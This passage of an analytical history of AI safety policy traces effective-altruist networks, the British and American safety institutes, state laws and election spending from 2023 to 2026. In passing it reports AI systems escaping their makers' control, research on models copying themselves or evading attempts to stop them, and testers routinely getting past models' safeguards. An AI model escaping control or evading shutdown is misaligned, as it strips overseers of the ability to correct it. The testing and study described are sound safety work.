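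His example shows that a dramatic threat can draw effort away from a real one, but not that existential risk from AI is equally unreal. Martin agreed that somebody should monitor that risk. He reported Russell's argument for worrying about it, which is that people are trying for the first time to build something cleverer than themselves and seem likely to succeed. If Russell is right, there may be no smaller disasters to learn from first. How much effort to devote to each danger therefore depends on how likely one thinks the larger one is, and the guests at Bletchley had, in Martin's words, a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" about that.

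### Why there were so few alliances

The two camps had only occasionally tried to work together. The Center for AI Safety supported some of the AI Now Institute's proposals in June, after its own statement had spread worldwide. Open Philanthropy had funded a fellow at the Center for Democracy & Technology. By early 2024 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, had also published an open letter on licensing AI that addressed present harms.

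Part of the reason was a disagreement about where the danger lies. People who worry about loss of control want to know what a model can do, and they can learn a lot about that in a laboratory. The civil society groups at Bletchley insisted that AI safety was more than "a purely scientific endeavor", because the same system can be harmless in one institution and harmful in another. They wanted testers to examine the employer, police force or welfare office using the system, and to ask whether that institution should use AI at all. The two methods could complement each other, but they need different experts, and the Taskforce had mostly hired people suited to laboratory testing.

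The network's ties to AI companies further distanced it from unions. Its donors had invested in Anthropic, and its researchers had colleagues at all the leading laboratories. Unions see such companies as employers they have to bargain with. The quiet strategy also gave the network little reason to look for allies. Its members could present a paper to the prime minister's advisers, so they didn't need the TUC to get a meeting, and a joint campaign with unions would have looked like the kind of political commitment that effective altruists had warned each other about.

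Civil society groups and the network agreed on a good deal of policy. During the summit, twelve of the attending organisations and individuals published a joint statement, in AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. They asked for laws requiring independent tests of AI systems throughout their development and use, legal liability when systems cause harm, and new powers for regulators to punish companies. Raji and Schaake signed it. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on an AI bill of rights, also signed, as did CLTR, which was part of the network.

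CLTR's signature shows that an alliance was possible. Most of the requests would also have helped people worried about extinction. A regulator that can demand test results from a recruitment firm can demand them from OpenAI, and a company that has to pay for the damage its model does will be more careful about releasing it. The signatories wrote that companies could not be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework". Sunak used nearly the same phrase at his closing press conference to explain why Britain needed an AI Safety Institute. The institute was a state body that tested models with the companies' permission, whereas the signatories wanted regulators and researchers to set the terms of access.

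The two sides would have found it harder to agree on licences for the most powerful models, since Raji thought these would protect monopolies. But they could have left licences out of an agreement. Four of Britain's national academies, including the Royal Society, managed to call for action on both immediate harms and existential risk in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

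Civil society groups had a bill to campaign for, because the science committee had recommended a narrowly focused AI bill. Ministers had to decide whether to include one in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. The speech, on 7 November, five days after the summit ended, did not include one. Clark told Mian that Parliament might not get another chance until 2025. CLTR and its fellow signatories had published their statement within a week of the speech, too late to build a campaign around it. A coalition that had started work in the spring might still have lost, because ministers had opposed new legislation since March, but ministers would have had to refuse the coalition publicly.

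### Where the public came in

The government gave the public a few ways to take part. People could put questions to Clifford on X on 2 October and to Michelle Donelan on LinkedIn two weeks later, and watch the opening speeches online. At the summit, Schaake's group recommended that governments put a wide cross-section of citizens, including young people, on their advisory boards. The science roundtable, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser, also concluded that "we need to hear from the public".

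The Sortition Foundation chose the 11 members of Connected by Data's People's Panel on AI at random to reflect the country's mix of ages, ethnic groups, regions and incomes (Joseph Rowntree Foundation, *Let's give people power over AI*). Over four days they went to Fringe events, questioned experts, tried AI tools and watched the summit's livestream. They discussed each day what they had learned, and then wrote recommendations. The Mozilla Foundation was among the project's supporters (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI*). When the panel presented its work, Antony Walker of techUK, whose organisation had a seat at Bletchley, said that people had heard plenty from technologists, business leaders and politicians but "haven't heard enough from the people" (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, 2023).

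Eleven people can't represent national opinion, but the experiment is relevant to the network's old fear that its messages would be garbled. The panel had the kind of long conversation that the Centre for Effective Altruism had recommended, and its members were ordinary people who had not volunteered out of an existing concern about AI. They followed the argument well enough to say what they wanted done. The method is too slow and expensive to reach a whole country, but the result suggests that the difficulty lay in the channels of communication rather than in the public's ability to understand.

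Surveys in Britain and the United States found plenty of unease about AI in 2023. That alone is weak evidence of political strength, because someone who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous may not think about it again for a year. Politicians care more about salience, meaning how high people rank an issue among their other concerns. The network's old belief that voters had other priorities was probably still true that November. Tracey Crouch, a Conservative MP on the science committee, said that she and some members of the public found the evidence on AI "quite frightening", but ministers had left the bill out of the King's Speech the day before without any sign that they feared losing votes over it.

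Officials and their guests mostly discussed public fear as an obstacle to selling AI. Some people at the pre-summit meetings wanted the government to talk more about AI's benefits, because scepticism and fear were "hindering its adoption". Clifford said that people would use AI only if it was safe, and that the way to get businesses to use it was to reassure the public about the underlying models. Sunak had also spoken of reassurance when he responded to the extinction statement in May. Public fear is a good reason to test models, but a government that tests them to reassure people can stop once they feel better, even if the danger remains.

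Organised pressure is harder to ignore, and on AI it came mainly from people with no ties to the network. Unions had members, offices and long experience of fighting employers. Authors and artists were furious that companies had trained models on their work, and Frank noted that they almost always called it theft. Most of the TUC's 5.5 million members had joined a union over pay and conditions and may never have heard of the letter, so they can't all be counted as AI campaigners. Still, the TUC could write to them, while the Center for AI Safety could write only to its signatories and newsletter readers.

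The few people who protested publicly about the risk of extinction from AI had little organisational support. PauseAI, a volunteer group that started in the Netherlands in spring 2023, held small demonstrations that year, including one at Bletchley Park. The network's large grants had gone to universities, think tanks and fellows. Going by arguments that circulated before ChatGPT, its donors had reasons to be wary of protesters. Placards allow even less nuance than tweets, and shouting at a company's staff could strain friendships with people who worked there. Two of the largest donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, had also invested in one of the companies that PauseAI wanted to stop.

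These drawbacks were real, but the donors had the money to find out how large they were. Even a tenth of what Open Philanthropy spent on its first fellows in Washington would have paid several organisers for a year to approach unions, churches and consumer groups, without staging any street protests.

The old assumption that the public was indifferent to the risks of AI was about half right. Human extinction from AI was probably a low priority for most people, and a rally against superintelligence in 2021 would probably have drawn very few. But people outside the network did organise around AI. By October 2023, the TUC and its partners had brought together unions, human rights groups and consumer bodies from several countries to complain about the use of AI in dismissals, loans and policing.

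## What lasted after the governments changed

Within fifteen months of the Bletchley summit, both governments that had led the 2023 turn were out of office. Labour won the British general election in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Anything that had depended on Sunak's interest or Biden's signature now needed other supporters. In July 2026, Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as British prime minister. By December 2026, both countries still employed people to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, but neither had a national law requiring companies to hand over their models for testing.

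### The American institute outlives the order

A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature, and Trump revoked Biden's on his first day. This ended the rule that the network had done most to shape, which required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

The US AI Safety Institute survived the order's revocation. In August 2024 it had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to models before their release, as TIME reported. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact in government, but its staff continued testing. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Developers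 often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which let testers see the models' underlying capabilities.

The centre had much less success getting anyone to act on its results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described it in mid-2026 as technically strong but sidelined. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.) In April the White House removed the centre's new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the testing agreements, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. That same month the government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The centre seems to have tested one of them a few days earlier, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision, which came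 out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match Trump's preferred term for AI. Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent agency was filling in. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) quoted two anonymous former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration would tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. Either could happen, because no law sets out what the centre must do or protects it from interference.

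In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. Biden had also relied on voluntary commitments in July 2023, but three months later he issued an order that companies had to obey.

### "Effective altruist" as an accusation

Opponents of AI regulation in Washington used "effective altruist" as an accusation well before Trump returned to office. Senator Cruz, in a letter to RAND, and The Federalist, in an article about a "pipeline" of officials, both treated Open Philanthropy's money as a reason to distrust the people it had supported. David Sacks, who became Trump's AI adviser, later made the same complaint about Open Philanthropy's influence on public opinion.

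The accusation was effective partly because many of the ties were real and the network had done little to publicise them. Critics who could show who had paid for an official's earlier job didn't have to explain why testing models was a bad idea. Because the network had worked quietly, it also had few well-known allies in either party who could say they wanted the same rules for their own reasons.

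It's harder to show that anyone lost a job because of the label. Paul Christiano, whom critics had attacked by name in 2024, was still the centre's head of AI safety in mid-2026, about a year and a half into Trump's term. Burns did lose his post, but Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. That hostility was towards a company, but the network's donors had funded the company's first years, and its enemies didn't always distinguish the company from the network.

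### The British institute grows

Labour kept the institute that Sunak had founded. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on risks such as weapons and cyber attacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The new remit made work like the institute's Bletchley demonstration of class bias less likely, and it set back the campaigners who had wanted Britain to define safety more broadly.

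The network's main concern remained after the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In late 2026 the institute listed research on whether AI systems do what people intend, how to control them if they don't, and whether they could copy themselves or evade attempts to stop them. It also studied how AI could influence people's views.

The institute's annual funding is about nine times that of its American counterpart. The institute gives its funding as £66 million a year, which is $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May 2026, when it reported that the American body would receive about $10 million that year. The newspaper also reported that the institute had the backing of £360 million (about $480 million) in government money. That is probably a total for five or six years, so comparing it with one year of American funding, a ratio of nearly fifty to one,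 would overstate the gap. The ratio falls to about six to one if the American figure includes that year's share of a $10 million government loan, which Transformer counted.

| | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly public funding | £66 million | $10 million, plus the loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British total in mid-2026 |
| Head in November 2026 | Henry de Zoete | An acting director |
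| Publication of results | Publishes some and keeps others private | Stopped in June 2026 |
| Power to make companies submit models | None | None |

Several people from 2023 still held senior roles. Ian Hogarth remained the institute's chair, and Chris Summerfield was a research director. De Zoete had left Downing Street with Sunak in 2024. He returned to government in March 2026 as an adviser in the technology department, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, and later became the institute's director. Labour brought him back even though he had been a special adviser in a Conservative-led education department.

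Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and Starmer's adviser on AI, and she briefly kept both jobs under Burnham. She gave them up at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce. Burnham had set up the taskforce in July under Lord Vallance. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) claimed that the taskforce would put AI at the centre of government "for the first time", although Sunak had brought the subject into Downing Street three years earlier.

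Of these four, only Leung had a clear tie to the network before ChatGPT. Before de Zoete, the institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, from GCHQ. The institute had become part of the security establishment, which probably protected it better than any connection to effective altruism could have.

The AI Security Institute's reputation also rested on results. In December 2025 it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of tests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that testers had once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but several hours for a later generation. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. The figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to the institute, since companies had their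 own reasons to strengthen their products.

More direct evidence comes from the documents that companies publish with new models. Transformer reported that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found, and none from the American centre. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. In January 2025 TIME had doubted whether the institute could use its tests to make AI safer. These accounts are some evidence that it can, at least when a company wants the help.

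### Access without a legal right

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. The episode shows what Britain had gained from three years of hiring.

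Five months later Anthropic declined to submit the next version, Mythos 5.1, to the institute, although it gave similar American organisations access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, drawing on Financial Times reporting, said this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before.

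*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported the refusal. By 25 September, OpenAI seemed to be refusing too. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models.

The institute's researchers were at least as skilled in September as in April. Their skill gave companies a reason to share models but couldn't force them to. Officials had accepted this weakness in 2023.

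Personal ties didn't prevent the refusal either. Anthropic had by then recruited Sunak, who founded the institute, and Liam Booth-Smith, his former chief of staff. Sunak's position was part-time and paid, and he said he would give the money to a charity that he and his wife had set up. In the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the watchdog agreed to the job on several conditions:

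- He must never use privileged information from his time as a minister.
- For two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the British government for Anthropic or start any contact with it on the company's behalf.
- For the same period, he must not advise the company on government contracts, and must limit his work to strategy, economics and geopolitics.

The committee saw no sign that Anthropic was rewarding him for anything he had done in office. It noted that he had met the company once, at the roundtable in May 2023, and that Anthropic approached him only after he had stopped leading the Conservative Party. But it acknowledged that people could see some of his policies as beneficial to a company like Anthropic.

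The conditions were less strict than they appeared, because the two years began when Sunak left Downing Street in July 2024. When the committee wrote to him in September 2025, the time-limited restrictions had about ten months left. They had expired before Anthropic withheld its model, although as an MP he remained under Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying. He described the job as internal and said he would have no contact with the government.

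### Labour's missing law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The voluntary system lacked such regulation, and Labour had a large majority. In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), written by a Labour supporter, complained that ministers had still not introduced a bill and blamed competing priorities. It called for a law that would prohibit the pursuit of superintelligence and make the institute the regulator.

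A year later there was still no bill. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, because AI systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. He was relying on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) sent as the institute's directors. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they told him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were highly uncertain. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

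Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* said that the latest Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It also promised to pass a cyber security bill but did not mention one on frontier AI. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent tests.

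A prime minister can create an institute, fund it and appoint its director without a new law. He can do this quickly if experts convince him, and his successor can keep the institute if it proves useful. Imposing a legal duty on companies takes time in Parliament, which ministers usually save for subjects that could win or lose them votes. The network had helped persuade three prime ministers in a row that the danger was serious, but for most of that time they had little reason to fear that voters would punish them for failing to legislate.

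This began to change in 2026. Burnham told the MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as a public issue since he took office in July. That September, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, had asked him in the Commons about Anthropic's refusal to submit its model. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that in the same week two Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for an international treaty.

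### Where broader support came from

Some of the new pressure came from people who had once relied on the quiet strategy, or who had been close to it and criticised it. Andrea Miotti, who in 2023 had accused effective altruists of being subservient to AI companies, went on to run Control AI, a campaign group. While Starmer was prime minister, the group persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Its method was different, but its backers included a familiar funder, Jaan Tallinn. Officials answered that existing regulators already covered AI.

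In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. In its 2023 extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety had asked for neither a particular policy nor the public's approval. Geoffrey Hinton signed both statements, but the new one also had supporters from far outside the network, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Prince Harry.

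Polls suggest that many people were receptive. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, reported in Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers. In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 congressional elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. These two polls asked different questions of different groups, so they can't show how fast opinion moved. But in a 2026 poll by Data for Progress, people were about evenly split on whether they viewed AI favourably.

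Worry about extinction was only part of this. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* linked the growing unease to data centres and to cyber attacks that used AI, and reported that 43 cities had voted to restrict data centres. In 2023 the network had mostly left such local and immediate grievances to others, but by 2026 they were helping Democrats win elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, described candidates in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere who defeated Republicans partly by campaigning against data centres and technology billionaires.

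### State laws and election money

American states passed AI safety laws although Congress had not. California's law, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out its law to affect policy in the rest of the country and abroad.

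California's law also preserves part of Biden's order by using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Experts had supplied the number, but legislators had to vote it into law for it to outlast Biden's presidency. The first attempt failed in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by Wiener that the legislature had passed. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored that bill.

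The AI industry then spent heavily to prevent more such laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that the group Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, to support candidates who wanted more oversight.

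| | Public First | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Winners among them | 10 | 41 |

The raw results favour Leading the Future, but many of its candidates had safe seats and no record on AI. Public First spent about three times as much per candidate, and its winners included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written Colorado's AI law. In June, Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary even though Public First had spent $15 million on him and Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him, so neither group could count on winning a seat by outspending the other.

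The defeat also led OpenAI employees to object strongly to a $25 million donation that Brockman planned to make to Leading the Future, and he dropped it. The employees had no formal power over his money, but OpenAI competes for scarce researchers and can't easily ignore them. The network had long hoped that friends inside the laboratories would influence their employers, and in this case they did so by objecting together.

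Public First was the closest thing American AI safety had to an electoral movement, but half of its money came from Anthropic, one of the companies it wanted to regulate. Rules that burden all the largest developers may suit Anthropic if it already follows them. The group's candidates can still want those rules for good reasons, but voters who dislike AI companies have little reason to think Public First represents them. Both AI groups also largely stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election, so the Democrats who won by campaigning on data centres probably had little help from them.

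In Congress, the results at first mattered less than the rules for passing a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had spent 2026 working on a bipartisan package. One part, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the most powerful models to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent reviews. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the package had reached the House floor. The package would also put state frontier safety laws under federal control, so a weak compromise could leave the public with less protection than California already gave it.

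Anthropic shared its own draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require outside reviews and let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable danger of soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or killing or badly hurting more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state laws.

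None of these proposals had become law by late November. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome determined opposition, and the president can veto any that pass. After the election, Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed to the 60-vote requirement and advised anyone serious about passing AI regulation to work on "a broad coalition for action".

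## Whether the turn would have happened without the networks

The British and American governments acted in 2023 although nobody had built a broad coalition. The network's quiet work may have succeeded, or governments might have acted anyway once ChatGPT became widely known. Haydn Belfield, a CSER researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, leaned towards the second view. He told Politico in September 2023 that existential-risk think tanks had petitioned the government for years about pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. Ministers now seemed more receptive, which he attributed to events: "I just think the world's gotten worse." He wasn't sure the think tanks had got any better at lobbying.

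If the network lobbied in 2021 much as it did in 2023, its lobbying can't explain why ministers changed their minds in 2023, but it could explain the policies they then chose, because a minister who suddenly wants an AI policy will tend to take one that someone has already written. Belfield may have understated how much the network had grown. CLTR was about a year old when the 2021 strategy came out, and the Center for AI Safety did not yet exist. He was speaking for an article about effective altruists' influence on the government, which gave him a reason to play that influence down.

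### Five explanations

Each of the main explanations implies something about what governments should have done, and when.

| If this was the main cause | One would expect | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shock of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Governments respond at about the same time, whether or not the network is strong there | The G7, the OECD and the EU all took up the new models in 2023, but Britain's March white paper stayed relaxed |
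| Sunak's wish for a legacy and a role for Britain after Brexit | Quick, visible, international projects that fade when he leaves office | Britain held a summit within months and passed no law, but Labour kept the institute |
| Company lobbying | Voluntary arrangements and a focus on future risks | Britain fits, but the United States ordered companies to report and the EU passed binding rules |
| Warnings from famous scientists | Policy changes soon after the warnings | Hinton left Google shortly before Sunak planned the summit, but ministers had already funded the Taskforce |
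| The network's preparation | Policies that match its earlier proposals, carried out partly by its own people | Governments adopted model testing and a computing threshold, but not licences or a pause |

The shock of ChatGPT best explains the timing. In *Governance fix*, Ulnicane studies the first international initiatives on generative AI, including work by the G7 and the OECD and the Bletchley summit. The network's own experts attribute much of the turn to ChatGPT. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), who helped write the best-known paper on regulating frontier AI, recalled that ChatGPT "caught the world off-guard" and started conversations across the globe.

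But people who saw the same chatbot worried about different things. Bruce Reed, in the White House, was as concerned about voice-cloning scammers as about biological weapons. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to a description of AI as a threat to humanity. The network already had such a description, but so did Hinton and the heads of the AI companies, so it is hard to credit any one of them with supplying it.

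Sunak's ambitions explain the form of Britain's response better than its focus on safety. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the summit "a big play" by the prime minister and thought voters were unlikely to notice its success. A leader who wanted an international role could have held a summit on AI in medicine instead. But Sunak could also have found the idea of leading on safety outside the network. The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former prime minister, argued that Britain had "the responsibility and opportunity" to create a framework for safe AI. It proposed requiring users of large amounts of computing power to show that they would use it responsibly.

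The companies had the access they needed to influence Sunak. Demis Hassabis briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Matt Clifford, who was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading companies, told TIME that governments had protocols for communicating with each other but had none for OpenAI and Anthropic until 2023. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) identifies 27 ways in which AI companies steer regulation and the public account of it. The list is a guide to what to look for, but evidence is still needed that a company used one of these methods to change a particular decision.

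The warnings of famous scientists probably sped up the government turn. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as being "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit, just after the extinction statement. But according to both accounts of his meeting with the company heads, he had the idea for the summit before the statement came out.

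### Policy windows and expert communities

These explanations can all be partly true. In the 1980s the American political scientist John Kingdon explained how such causes combine by describing three processes that mostly run separately: people come to see something as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the public mood or the people in office change. Occasionally a problem, a ready proposal and political will briefly coincide, which he called a policy window. Advocates with a proposal ready can then attach it to the problem, while those who start drafting after the window opens may finish too late.

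Britain's 2023 turn fits this description, but so would almost any policy in hindsight, since somebody always had a problem, a proposal and a reason to act. The theory is more useful for asking whether the proposal existed before the problem became urgent. Parts of the plan for testing models did, but another proposal was ready too. In April 2023 ministers wanted the Taskforce to build "sovereign" British AI, and they gave priority to safety only in June. Having a plan ready helped the network, but it didn't guarantee that ministers would choose it.

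Scholars who apply Kingdon's theory to AI have mostly studied the companies. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, treat ChatGPT as an event that focused attention on AI and further concentrated power in the largest technology firms. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who invest time and money in promoting a proposal. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) extend the term to companies that do this at several stages of policymaking and in several fields at once. On that reading, the network wasn't the only group that had prepared for the policy window, and it was far from the richest.

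Peter Haas, another American political scientist, was more interested in the experts. In 1992 he described an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about causes and standards of evidence, and want similar policies. Common examples include the scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against nuclear missiles.

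Belfield had applied this idea to AI three years before he spoke to Politico. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, used five conditions, taken from the political scientist Mai'a Cross, under which experts are likely to persuade governments:

- The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
- The experts can reach decision-makers and understand them.
- The field has respected data, and the experts' aims fit those of existing institutions.
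- They get involved early, or while officials are still settling technical details.
- They are credible, and more united than their opponents.

He thought that the AI community met these conditions in 2020, but that its opportunity to influence policy might be shrinking as the subject became less new and more political. He added that technical breakthroughs could keep creating new policy problems, which is roughly what ChatGPT did.

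Belfield's "AI community" was much wider than the network. It included campaigners against autonomous weapons, Google employees who opposed a military contract, and the AI Now Institute. By November 2023 parts of it were arguing with each other over the Bletchley agenda, so it wasn't very united. The network alone fits Haas's definition better. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues found that the AI safety community had close ties, used its own jargon and relied heavily on trust and reputation. These traits helped it gain influence but risked making its members think alike.

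The network was weakest on recognised expertise. In 2021 a minister had little reason to treat existential-risk researchers as authorities on computer science. Hinton and Bengio's late change of mind mattered so much because it gave the argument about existential risk that authority in 2023.

### How "frontier AI" reached the government

The history of one idea shows more precisely what the network contributed. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, August 2021) proposed that governments measure what AI systems can do and track their progress over time. The March 2023 white paper cited this proposal. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do much of the work themselves, so that public servants would understand the technology and companies couldn't "mark their own work". They suggested starting with small pilots, such as competitions to find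 weaknesses in widely used computer vision systems.

Whittlestone and Clark's main example was bias in facial recognition. NIST, the American standards agency, had already tested more than a hundred commercial systems and found large differences in how well they worked for different groups of people, so the network did not invent government testing of AI. Whittlestone and Clark imagined governments examining products that any customer could buy, and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal information. They mentioned the longer-term risks of broad-purpose systems but did not propose special tests for extreme dangers.

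In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguished tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities from tests of whether it tends to use them harmfully. It listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyber attacks, help with weapons, manipulation and a model's ability to copy itself out of its makers' control. It defined "extreme" harm as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It recommended that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if it could do that much harm when misused or when pursuing the wrong aims.

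"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also called for outside researchers and independent auditors to examine models, though it noted that there were still too few auditors. It said that in a mature system, a developer might need permission from an auditor or regulator before a risky training run. Whittlestone and Clark, who had not asked for privileged access in 2021, were among the paper's 21 authors.

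Thirteen of the paper's 21 authors worked for AI companies, ten of them at Google DeepMind, including Allan Dafoe, who had founded GovAI. Three other authors, Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and Jade Leung, had roles with the Taskforce by November. Nobody can neatly separate the network's ideas from the companies' in a paper like this. But before ministers had named the Taskforce's chair, the paper had already described much of what the Taskforce went on to do.

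People were using the word "frontier" for AI before 2023. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich traced the term in Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) after Jack Stilgoe, a critic of the summit, said OpenAI had coined it. She found it in news reports from 2018, several of them Chinese, where it meant advanced AI in general. In 2023 the network and the companies gave it more specific meanings.

| Date in 2023 | Who | What they meant by "frontier" |
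| --- | --- | --- |
| May | Shevlane and colleagues | Models about as capable as the best existing ones, or more so, and different in scale, design or abilities |
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | Highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety |
| 10 July | GovAI's summary of that paper | Much the same, but "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security" |
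| 26 July | The Frontier Model Forum, set up by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft | Large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones |
| September | The British government, on the Taskforce's new name | The same wording as GovAI's summary |
| By the summit | The British government, on the summit's scope | General-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones |

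*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, had 24 authors, who noted that not all of them endorsed every claim. Whittlestone, by then at CLTR, and Leung, still at OpenAI, were among the six listed first. CLTR presented this paper on licensing to Sunak's advisers in Downing Street. The paper can't have been the source of the companies' promise of access, because Sunak had already announced that on 12 June.

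The network almost certainly affected the government's language. When the Taskforce changed its name in September, the government explained "frontier AI" with a phrase that matches GovAI's summary word for word. The phrase is long enough that coincidence is very unlikely. GovAI grew out of FHI, a tie that predates ChatGPT, and the network's contact with Sunak's advisers is documented. This is better evidence of influence than any for the 2021 strategy.

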